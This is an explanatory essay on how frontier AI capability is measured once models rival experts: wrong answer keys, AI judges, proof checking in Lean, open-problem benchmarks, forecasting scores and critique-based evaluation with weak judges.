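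Such statistics can only suggest that an answer key is wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged 6 of 165 GPQA Diamond items because weaker models guess on them and stronger models agree on an option that the key marks wrong. Either those six keys are wrong, or the stronger models chose wrong options that the question writers had designed to look right. The audit leans towards the second explanation. The method also can't detect an item on which the stronger models and the key share the same wrong answer, because the pattern of responses looks normal.

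The largest corrections come from physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists at Yale and elsewhere reviewed questions from six benchmarks and decided whether the model, the grader or the benchmark was at fault. On the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises, they reviewed 152 cases in which GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed every time, and found the model at fault in four. In one of the others, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the answer key gave (√6/18)P. The two are equal, but the grading program compared how the formulas were written and gave no credit.

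| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions kept | GPT-5.6-Sol before | GPT-5.6-Sol after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The score on Humanity's Last Exam rose only because questions were dropped, not because the model got more of them right. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 96 right answers, and 78.7% on 116 questions is about 91. The physicists were right to drop any defective question, but they had reviewed only those that GPT-5.6-Sol always failed, so a defective question stayed in if the model happened to agree with the key. The original score was too low, but the corrected one is therefore probably somewhat too high.

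CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, gives stronger evidence because the physicists kept all but one of its questions. They had to repair 29, for example by adding a missing condition. An author can easily leave out such a condition because an expert in the field may assume it without noticing.

CritPt's official answers are secret, so the physicists who reviewed 56 of its 70 questions derived their own. By their answers, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 before any questions were repaired. Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% on all 70. Even if every answer it marked correct was among the 56, the model's score on them would be only about 40%, so the two expert marking schemes differ by at least 40 points. Outsiders can't tell how much of that gap comes from the official key and how much from the program that applied it.

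Humanity's Last Exam has had broader revisions than the corrected editions from its organisers. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project by the Chinese company Alibaba, systematically checked the exam and published revised questions. Scores on different versions aren't comparable, so a reader has to know which edition a company used.

### Fifty physics calculations

In October, the physicists Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents in *TheoPhysEval* on 50 problems whose solutions nobody had published. The problems came from specialists in fields from fluid flow to black holes. One is to find how wide the first streaks are when a fluid flows over a flat plate. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Most change the setup of recent work in a way that leads to a new answer. The organisers turned the answers into hard-to-guess numbers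 that a program could mark.

With web access, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right, at a total cost of $116, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Without it, both got 46. The organisers ran each test only once, so a gap of three problems could be due to chance.

Astra's score was lower at first because it seemed to have failed several more problems. The organisers went back to the specialists who had supplied those problems, and the specialists found subtle errors in their solutions. In every case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer. If the organisers had trusted the original answer key, they would have reported the specialists' errors as weaknesses of the model.

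This check covered only answers that differed from the key, because nobody has a reason to recheck an answer that matches it. That would be a serious gap on a multiple-choice test, but it matters less here because two separate calculations rarely produce the same wrong number to several digits unless they use the same wrong formula.

The specialists' errors also provide a rough human baseline, which the study otherwise lacks. On the same 50 problems, the specialists, who knew them best, made several mistakes and Astra made one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the specialists, who were preparing test questions rather than sitting an exam, and to Astra, because some of the specialists had used AI tools. Still, it supports the organisers' view that leading models may already be better than the best physicists at this kind of calculation.

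Astra's one failure was a problem that no agent solved. Solvers were given a curve and had to find a simple differential equation that produces it. The problem's author had started with the equation and drawn the curve, which is far easier than the reverse. An author can therefore still write a problem that is too hard for a stronger solver if they start from the answer.

The experts in this study knew less than the system until they had a reason to look again, but they could then follow the calculation and admit that the model was right. This is harder for graders who can't do the work at all.

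### When the grader is a model

Expert time is scarce. Ansari and colleagues left 14 of CritPt's 70 challenges unreviewed because they lacked people with the right expertise. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the shortage will get worse, since only the hardest items still separate the best models and only a few experts can write them. In their economic model, the cost of a new item rises faster and faster with its difficulty. They assume this instead of deriving it, and their evidence on experts' pay comes from a company that supplies such experts. Still, it is plausible that harder items cost more.

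Most developers therefore use another model as the grader, often called a judge. Comparing an answer with a key gets harder as the questions get harder. Ballon and colleagues studied this with Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-style problems. They first checked every problem by hand and set aside 247 that a grader can't mark against a short answer, such as those that ask for a proof or refer to a missing picture. Five models then answered the remaining 4,181, and two judges marked the results. One was Omni-Judge, a cheap model that the benchmark's makers trained for it, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

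The choice of judge changed the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro came first only when GPT-5 mini graded the answers. The judges differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems, where Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did but scored Kimi K2 Thinking 4 points higher. The ranking would have stayed the same if the judges' scores had differed by the same amount for every system.

The judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases. In 14, the benchmark was at fault, usually because the answer key was wrong or incomplete. With those excluded, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements. Its most common error was treating equal expressions as different. In one case, the key gave the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5 simplified it to n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. For n = 3, the sum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and the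 formula also gives 4, but proving that they agree for every n takes some mathematics.

The 96.4% figure applies to a weak judge, and only to cases where a better judge disagreed with it. The mathematicians didn't check the answers on which both judges agreed, and both can be wrong. In 28 replies, GPT-5 pointed out that a problem referred to a missing picture and asked for the picture. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

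A better judge doesn't help if the answer key is wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The answer key lists only four pairs, the largest being 3 and 1. GPT-5 correctly gave a general rule that also includes 9 and 2, for which mn − 1 is 17 and m² + n² is 85, or 5 × 17. GPT-5 mini, acting as a judge, followed its instructions to trust the key and marked the answer wrong. Omni-Judge accepted the answer, but for bad reasons.

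Without an answer key, a judge has to know the subject. According to *JudgeBench* (2024), GPT-4o did no better than chance at picking which of two answers to a hard question was correct. AI judges have improved since, and when one now disagrees with a person, the person isn't obviously right. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a panel of AI judges and a human grader disagreed on 121 of 1,000 proofs. A stronger model re-marked 40 of these without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the panel on 18 and the human on 22. The stronger model's verdicts are weak evidence, because models can make the same mistakes as each other.

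### Why a weak judge saves at most half the expert labels

Evaluators can combine the two kinds of grader. A cheap judge marks a very large number of answers, experts mark a small random sample of them, and the sample is used to correct the judge's bias. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 100,000 answers. On a sample of 500, the experts accept 90% and the judge again accepts 80%. The judge is 10 points too harsh, so the evaluators add 10 points and report 90%. In general,

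corrected score = judge's average on all answers + average of (expert's mark − judge's mark) on the sample

The correction removes the bias, but its precision depends on the size of the expert sample. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the evaluated system's answers, no unbiased method can cut the number of expert marks needed by more than half, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

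The table assumes a system that gets 900 of every 1,000 answers right. It shows how many labels used with a judge would be as informative as 1,000 labels without one.

| Judge | Wrong answers it rejects | Right answers it rejects | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 1,000 |
| Misses some, rejects some | 50 of 100 | 50 of 900 | 802 |
| Too strict | 100 of 100 | 100 of 900 | 556 |
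| Much better than the system | 100 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 101 |

The first three judges each misjudge 100 answers, as many as the system itself gets wrong. The strict one is the most useful of the three because everything it accepts is right, so experts only need to check the answers it rejects. But half of those are also right, so the experts still have to find the system's errors among them. The last judge makes a tenth as many mistakes, and nearly all of the answers it rejects are wrong.

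The judge that accepts everything agrees with the truth 90% of the time but saves nothing. A high agreement rate is therefore poor evidence that a judge is useful, though developers often cite it in support of AI judges.

The best possible saving is a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. When the judge is no more accurate than the system, ρ² is at most one half, so the factor is at most 2. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, and found savings below a factor of 2 in every case except when leading models judged a much weaker model.

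The theorem assumes that each answer is marked either right or wrong, that the experts' sample is random, and that the method knows nothing about the judge in advance. A version for judges that give probabilities has the same limit for the standard correction method. The most important assumption is that judging is about as hard as answering. If an answer is much easier to check than to find, a judge that couldn't have found it may still mark it accurately, and the limit doesn't apply.

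Some later work relaxes these assumptions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting answers into the estimate. Knowing those rates reliably could further reduce the number of labels needed, but the rates can differ for a new system, as they did for Gemini and Kimi.

Evaluators may also want only a forecast or a ranking, not an exact score. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), older models compared pairs of answers, and their verdicts helped predict the results of 16 newer models. These predictions were better than those from marking each answer separately, and the choice of judge among three strong older models made little difference. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a judge can often pick the better of two answers without being able to determine how often either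 system is right.

### What does it mean to win against a professional?

Much professional work has no answer key. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, covers tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced members of each occupation compare a model's work with a professional's on the same task, without knowing which is which, and say which they prefer. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under 48% of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Companies have since released several newer generations of models, so both figures are out of date.

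A win rate of 71% means that graders preferred the model's work to a professional's, or rated the two equal, in 71 out of 100 comparisons. It doesn't show how strongly they preferred it. Since the model is compared with an experienced professional and not the best in the field, even a 100% win rate wouldn't show that it is superhuman.

The rate also depends on how well graders recognise better work. Suppose there are no ties and graders pick the better answer a fixed share of the time.

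| Tasks on which the model's answer is better | Graders right 90% of the time | Graders right 70% of the time | Graders right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 74% | 62% | 50% |
| 100% | 90% | 70% | 50% |

If graders pick the better answer 70% of the time, a model that is better on every task wins only 70% of comparisons, and further improvement can't raise its win rate. Graders may also become less accurate as models improve, because the remaining advantages are harder to see. If their accuracy fell from 90% to 70% while a model went from being better on 80% of tasks to being better on all of them, its win rate would drop from 74% to 70%.

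Graders' mistakes can also be systematic. A tax adviser who has never heard of a recent ruling may think the model invented it, so the model's win rate could fall below 50% because its memos are right. A well-formatted memo with an error could win because the adviser doesn't notice the error.

Panels of experts are also hard to reassemble. *EuroExec* (2026), which had people grade models' work on management decisions, notes that a different group of graders would produce different numbers. Adding newer models to the study becomes impractical once the original experts are no longer available.

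A checklist makes marking more consistent, but it fixes what counts as good work before anyone has seen the answers. For ByteDance's *Xpertbench* (2026), experts wrote 1,346 tasks based on their own work in fields such as finance, law and medicine. Most tasks have a checklist of 15 to 40 weighted items that a good answer should cover, and an AI judge ticks them off using examples marked by experts. The best model scored 66%, which leaves room for improvement by the experts' own standard. However, a model that finds a way to avoid a lawsuit altogether may lose the points for preparing the defence.

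### Can superhuman skill go unnoticed?

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim argues more generally that in most fields, we lose the ability to tell how good a system is at about the point where it overtakes us. By "superhuman" he means far better than the best people, not just slightly better. He asks the reader to imagine grandmasters grading the moves of chess programs, starting in 1970. This would have worked for decades, because the programs were weaker than the graders, but it would have begun to fail by the late 1990s, since the move a grandmaster prefers isn't always the one that wins. Chess avoided the problem because programs can be rated by playing each other, but most fields have no such contest.

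TheoPhysEval partly supports Manheim's view. Physicists could confirm that Astra was right, but because it answered 49 of 50 questions correctly, the test can't measure how far ahead of them Astra is. He makes an exception for mathematics, where people can check proofs they could not have found.

His argument is weakest where events later settle the question. For example, the practitioners who predicted the results of A/B tests did no better than chance, so they would have been useless as graders. But the products' users had already decided each test, so a system that predicted every result correctly would have scored 100%. Weather forecasts and predictions of laboratory results can be scored the same way.

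Manheim considers a system that finds cancers on scans before any doctor can see them. Suppose radiologists find 20 cancers in 1,000 scans, and doctors who examine the patients a year later find that 8 more had early cancers at the time of the scans. The system flags the first 20, 6 of the other 8, and 4 healthy people. Graded against the radiologists' labels, it raised 10 false alarms, but the records a year later show that 6 of those were cancers the radiologists had missed.

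He thinks it unlikely that anybody would go back and check. That seems too pessimistic for cancer, since many screening programmes already track cancers that appear between screenings. He is right that a benchmark whose labels were fixed on the day of the scan would penalise the system for as long as people used the benchmark.

Outcomes can also be too rare or too limited to measure a large lead. Manheim says self-driving cars already have fewer accidents than people, but because they have to obey speed limits, nobody learns whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds. Comparing systems by their accidents also takes longer as the systems improve. If one system averages a serious crash every 10 million miles and another every 20 million, they will have had about 20 and 10 crashes after 200 million miles each. But two equally safe systems would split 30 crashes at least that unevenly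 about one time in ten.

Medical treatment is harder still, because a patient gets one treatment and nobody sees what the other would have done. Manheim expects doctors to reject a superhuman system's best advice as a mistake and never find out that it was right. A randomised trial could prove them wrong by giving half the patients the treatment their doctor prefers and half the one the system prefers, then comparing survival rates, even if no doctor could explain the result. But doctors and an ethics committee would first have to agree to give patients a treatment that looks wrong to them.

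## How can answers be checked when no expert could have produced them?

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication. People can therefore grade answers they could never have found, as long as there is a quick and reliable check. Without one, evaluators can still look for contradictions, or have AI systems search each other's answers for mistakes and ask people to judge only the reported mistakes.

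### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. An author writes a statement and a proof in it, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. It makes no difference who wrote the proof or how long it is. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, describes checking Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody had to read all those lines, but the blogger's own computer ran out of memory, and the job needed a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores.

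Lean can't check whether the statement is the one people care about. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like this theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the code as a well-formed statement but would never accept a proof of it, so somebody would eventually notice the mistake. A true statement that is weaker than it looks is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

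An outside committee of five reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists and published its findings in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. The version of the proof written for human readers has 1,147 pages (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). A computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, so the committee concentrated on whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. In early November, the committee was still comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. It found the formal theorem a little too weak to show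 that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee then wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

A formal theorem can be weaker than the claim it is meant to support. Suppose someone announces a new prime number with a billion digits, but the theorem they prove in Lean is only that the number is odd and has a billion digits. Lean would be right to accept the proof, although any odd number of that length would satisfy the theorem. A reader has to notice that the theorem doesn't require the number to be prime, add that condition and check whether the number meets it.

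A paper can also come with Lean code that proves something other than its main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but readers would be wrong to assume that Lean has checked a paper's main theorem just because the paper comes with Lean code.

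Reading a theorem's statement can itself be a large job. The company Axiom Math used AI agents to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines, and the Xena post's writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence, but only against one kind of error. If a definition accidentally left out a real group, the list would be incomplete and the theorem false, so no proof would exist, whereas a definition that let in something extra would leave the theorem weaker but still provable.

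### Unsolved problems as test items

An unsolved problem has no answer key that could contain errors or leak into training data. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* introduces a collection of such problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Epoch wanted a fixed list to measure systems against because news of AI discoveries in mathematics doesn't show how often systems try and fail.

Epoch AI includes a problem only if mathematicians have seriously tried to solve it and a program, called a verifier, can check a proposed solution. Most problems therefore ask for a specific object. One asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. There are 2 to the power of 446,224 ways to fill the grid, far too many to search, but a verifier has to compare only 222,778 pairs of rows.

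The change log on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page shows that credit can be hard to assign even when the solution is certain. In August 2026, Epoch provisionally marked one problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher credited the solution to three people and Claude. A day earlier, Epoch had marked another problem, about the Mathieu group M23, as solved by humans. A member of the team that solved it said that separating the human reasoning from the AI's would be "practically impossible". In September, Epoch introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve alone.

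Epoch AI retires each problem once somebody solves it, because a later system could repeat the published solution. Epoch therefore reports which problems AI has solved and gives no percentage scores. A percentage would also be hard to interpret, since some of the problems may ask for objects that don't exist. Epoch guesses that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, are impossible for this reason. On a list of 50 problems, the highest possible score would then be at most 45 and probably above 30.

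One problem on the list amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. GeekRadar (2026) reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in papers dated December 4, 2026, with the main result proved in Lean. Epoch's verifier is a separate check that accepts only a solution in the format the problem specifies.

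People still have to judge whether a problem is worth solving. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced that AI had settled a conjecture Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 and had tried several times to prove without success. Brian had placed it in the lowest of four tiers of importance, "Moderately Interesting". Epoch later removed what appears to be the same problem because it did not meet even that standard. It also removed two problems whose verifiers would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, says on its podcast that the bottleneck is thinking of interesting unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check, and that AI systems aren't very good at finding them.

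A system that solves one of these problems has done what everyone who tried before had failed to do. That is more impressive than beating a human baseline, but it doesn't allow a fair comparison with mathematicians in general, because Epoch chose problems that people had failed to solve and removes any that people solve later. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam similarly chose questions that models had failed. Many of Epoch's problems may also have had only a few people working on them for a few months.

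A companion test uses Lean in place of custom verifiers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their importance and difficulty. A system can succeed by proving or disproving the conjecture, so a problem is still usable if its conjecture is false. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none.

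With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved three more problems. It disproved one conjecture in two attempts out of four and proved two others in one attempt out of three, so a single attempt underestimates what it can do. But all 172 attempts on the remaining problems failed, and the whole effort cost over $220,000.

A model may also fail this test because it can't write its proof in Lean. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite. A model could therefore find a correct proof and still run out of money before Lean accepted it. The published scores are from September, and leading models have changed since then.

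### Questions about the future

Later events can also show which answers were right, as they did for the A/B tests, and nobody can know the answers to questions about the future in advance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares people and bots on the forecasting site Metaculus, using questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring but about 20 points a year before that.

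If these are points on Metaculus's usual logarithmic scale, a 20-point lead means the people typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, for example 61% instead of 50%. A 0.26-point lead would be the difference between 50% and 50.1%. The bots had therefore matched a team of professionals, a much stronger baseline than an average person.

Scoring forecasts against actual events is fair but slow, especially when comparing two strong forecasters. Suppose a certain kind of event happens 70% of the time, and one system always forecasts 70% while another always forecasts 65%. On the logarithmic scale, the better system scores 7.4 points more than the other when the event happens and 15.4 points less when it doesn't. On average it leads by 0.7 × 7.4 − 0.3 × 15.4, or about 0.56 points. Individual results vary so much that it would take about 1,400 unrelated questions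 for this lead to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

### Contradictions without an answer key

An evaluator can check whether a system's answers contradict each other without knowing which answers are correct. A forecast for 2045, for example, can't be marked until then, but it can be compared now with the system's forecasts for other years. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed asking a system related questions whose answers have to fit together. They found that GPT-4 forecast sports records that got worse in later years, a chess engine gave opposite assessments of equivalent positions, and an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record.

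Suppose a system gives these three forecasts.

| Question | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Will people land on Mars by the end of 2040? | 45% |
| Will people land on Mars by the end of 2045? | 40% |
| Will 2045 end without any such landing? | 50% |

Any landing by 2040 is also a landing by 2045, so the second forecast shouldn't be lower than the first. The last two forecasts are for opposite outcomes, so they should add up to 100%, but they add up to 90%. The second gives a 40% chance of a landing by 2045, while the third implies a 50% chance. Whatever probability the evidence supports, at least one of these two forecasts is off by 5 points or more.

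The evaluator can also find a better pair of forecasts without knowing what will happen. The third forecast implies a 50% chance of a landing, and the second gives 40%. Averaging them gives 45% for a landing and 55% for no landing. The next table shows the sum of squared errors for each pair, where lower is better.

| Pair of forecasts | If people land by 2045 | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 50% | 0.610 | 0.410 |
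| 45% and 55% | 0.605 | 0.405 |

The consistent pair wins either way, although by very little.

Looking for contradictions is a good way to find mistakes, because a contradiction proves that something is wrong. But a system can also be wrong without contradicting itself. Another system might answer 3%, 5% and 95%, which are consistent. If people landed on Mars in 2039, its squared errors on the last two questions would add up to 1.805, about three times those of the system that contradicted itself. A system can also pass the checks by answering one question and calculating the other answers from it. Counting contradictions is therefore a poor way to decide which of two forecasters is better.

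### Judging errors instead of answers

People can often recognise a specific mistake in an answer even when they couldn't confirm that the whole answer is right. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, build a benchmark on this difference. They designed it for what they call the post-comprehension regime, a situation in which existing methods can no longer detect significant improvements in leading models. It begins when at least one of four conditions holds:

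- People can't reliably write questions that are hard enough.
- They can't check a proposed reference answer.
- They can't judge a whole answer.
- They can't tell a hard question from an ambiguous or faulty one.

Parts of mathematics already meet some of these conditions. Epoch doesn't know which of its open problems are hard and which have no solution. But people can still judge whole answers if they are short. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts met for two days in October to grade the results. The best system solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven. Grading 1,147 pages of Yang–Mills theory would have been much harder for the same experts.

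Marro and colleagues don't think proof checkers solve the problem, because many tasks are hard to formalise and a formal statement can be wrong. They also argue that when a formal proof is too long to read, people have to trust the AI that wrote it. That objection is weaker, because Anthropic's 13-million-line proof requires trust in Lean and in the wording of the theorem, but not in Claude.

Their method needs a "witness", which is evidence that proves an answer wrong, such as a counterexample, a failed software test or a slip in algebra. A judge can check a witness by looking at only a small part of the answer. One answer in their experiment gave the formula for the Hilbert–Schmidt norm of a mathematical operator but called it the trace norm. Both norms measure the operator's size, but if its eigenvalues are 3 and 4, the trace norm is 3 + 4 = 7 and the Hilbert–Schmidt norm is √(3² + 4²)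 = 5. A judge with a textbook can confirm the mistake from a single line.

In the test, one model writes a question and answers it, and all the other models look for faults in both. If the judges uphold even one objection, the question is discarded. This prevents a model from winning with questions that nobody, including the model itself, can answer.

The other models then answer each question that passes. The model that wrote the question either accepts an answer or writes a critique claiming that the answer contains an error, that the question is faulty, or that the answer is too obscure or incomplete for anyone to verify with reasonable effort. That model wins if the judges uphold a claim of error or obscurity, or if the other model fails to answer. If they uphold a claim that the question is faulty, all results on that question are dropped. Otherwise the answering model wins.

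Each side can argue for up to five turns, then the models not involved in the dispute vote. People step in only when the vote isn't unanimous. They rule on a narrow point, such as whether a counterexample works, and if they can't decide, the result doesn't count.

An answer therefore counts as "correct" if no critic has shown it to be wrong, and a better critic may later overturn that judgment. Marro and colleagues see this as an advantage, because evaluators can rerun the old questions with stronger critics instead of writing new ones. But a score can also fall without any change in the model or its answers.

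### From wins and losses to a ranking

The ranking uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which models play against questions:

P(win) = σ(β − α − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

P(win) is the chance that the answering model wins. The answering model has strength β, and the model that wrote the question has strength α. The last term, δ, is how much harder the question is than the ones that model usually writes. When α = 1, the formula gives these chances.

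| Answering model | Typical question (δ = 0) | Harder question (δ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 73% | 27% |
| β = 4 | 95% | 73% |

Nobody has to label questions as easy or hard in advance, because a program estimates all three quantities from the results.

The formula has no separate term for skill at finding errors, so α combines skill at writing hard questions with skill at catching wrong answers. An answer may survive because the question was easy or because the critic missed a mistake, and the result looks the same in both cases. A high β may therefore partly reflect errors that nobody caught.

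### What the experiment found

Marro and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model was asked to write one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven were to answer it, which would have given 352 questions and 2,464 answers. The filter removed many of these, and 1,897 results counted towards the ranking. GPT-3.5 produced a valid question in only 8 areas, even with five tries at each, while the four strongest models succeeded in all 44.

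The human judges, who all had a master's degree or a doctorate in mathematics or computer science, spent about 90 hours on their rulings. They made 186, two thirds of them in preliminary experiments and earlier attempts to generate questions. If the 90 hours cover all of these, each ruling took about half an hour. Checking thousands of complete solutions would take far more than 90 hours.

The ranking of the eight models by β had an average rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.85 with their results in three mathematics contests (1 would mean the same order). Much of this correlation can come from the wide gap between two groups of models. On one contest, the 2025 AIME, the four strongest scored between 89% and 96% and the other four between 6% and 20%. A ranking that put the strong group above the weak one but ordered the models at random within each group would have an average correlation of 0.76.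 As with the Epoch index, a high correlation across such a wide range is weak evidence that the method can rank the strongest models.

A consistency check on the surviving answers is more encouraging. If two answers to the same question contradict each other and both survive, the critics have missed at least one error. A newer model, GPT-5.4, compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers and found 160 contradictions, or 4.2%. Most involved one of the weaker models. Among the four strongest, only 3 of 1,570 pairs conflicted. Strong models could still agree on a wrong answer, which this check wouldn't detect.

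### Can people judge systems that are stronger than they are?

The method is meant for a time when AI systems are much better at mathematics than the people who judge them. Researchers can't yet test it directly under those conditions, so Marro and colleagues used weak models as stand-ins for people. They replaced the human judges with each of the eight models in turn and compared the resulting rankings with the original. Even with GPT-3.5 as the judge, the answering models kept the same order. With any of the eight as judge, at most one pair of neighbours in a ranking swapped places.

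The experiment in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* doesn't show that the rankings hold up "even when the human judges are weaker than the systems being judged", although the paper's plain-language summary says they do.

Human rulings had little influence on the ranking. In the main experiment, people ruled on only 44 disputes about answers, or 2.3% of the 1,897 results. They also made 17 rulings about questions and their authors' own answers. If the weak models replaced only the human judges, a ranking of eight very unequal models would hardly change, whatever the weak models decided.

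It was also easy to judge most critiques correctly. When the panel of models was unanimous, it sided with the critic 566 times and with the answering model 10 times. A judge who upheld every critique without reading it would have agreed with the panel in 98% of these cases.

The debate also helped the judges. Under their instructions, if the answering model conceded a mistake, that confirmed the critique. A weak judge can notice a concession without following the mathematics. In the dispute over the trace norm, the answering model conceded, and GPT-3.5 explained that this showed the critique was valid, but then wrongly voted for the other side.

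Marro and colleagues also support their inference by comparing GPT-3.5's answers with its critiques. GPT-5.4 judged that GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly but that 95% of its critiques were right. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. However, the 95% seems to count almost only critiques that alleged an error. GPT-3.5's F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed errors, is 0.976. The formula gives that value if GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.4 never both found an answer sound (2 × 0.953 ÷ 1.953). The other seven models' scores fit the same pattern almost exactly. So when a weak model alleges an error, it is usually right. But the 95% doesn't show how many errors the model overlooks, which matters a great deal in a system where an answer counts as correct until somebody finds its mistake.

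People could still answer the questions used in the study. One sample question asks for the singular points and genus of a plane curve, which a graduate student could work out. The researchers could compare weak judges with people because the people understood the disputes. But the method was built for questions that people can't answer. On those, a strong system might defend a wrong answer with an argument whose flaw no human judge can find, and there would be no better judge to reveal the mistake.

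A narrow question can also take a lot of knowledge to settle. Five leading specialists worked for weeks on whether a formal theorem describes Yang–Mills theory, which is a single yes-or-no question about a small part of a very long proof.

A better test would use disputes whose answers are known for certain but that the judges couldn't settle on their own. Researchers could take theorems that Lean has checked, change one step in some of the proofs so that it is provably false, and have strong models argue for and against each step, with undergraduates as judges. If the undergraduates ruled correctly on mathematics they couldn't have done themselves, even when the stronger debater was defending the false step, that would be good evidence for generalizing from weak models to people.

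### Fields without local evidence of error

Mathematics and programming suit this method because a single counterexample or failed test can refute a claim. Marro and colleagues say it doesn't suit subjective judgements, or proofs that show something exists without producing an example. They leave open whether it could work for ethics, creative writing or policy analysis.

Forecasts also lack local evidence of error. If a system says there is a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been right. The system's errors show up only over many forecasts, or when its forecasts contradict each other. Medical advice is similar, because nobody sees what would have happened under a different treatment. No single page proves that a novel is bad either, though a critic can point to a dull one.

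In many professional tasks, some errors are easy to check and others are hard. If a legal memo cites a case that doesn't exist, a judge can confirm the error in a minute. But a memo that recommends settling a lawsuit the client would have won may contain no false statements. A benchmark built on critiques would catch the invented case and miss the bad advice, so it could rank a careful but mediocre lawyer above a brilliant one who gets a citation wrong.

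## How are people measured once a machine is the standard?

A chess player who finishes a game online can see within seconds which moves were mistakes, according to a program that even the world champion can't beat. This works like a benchmark that scores the player, with the positions as the items and the program's preferred moves as the answer key.

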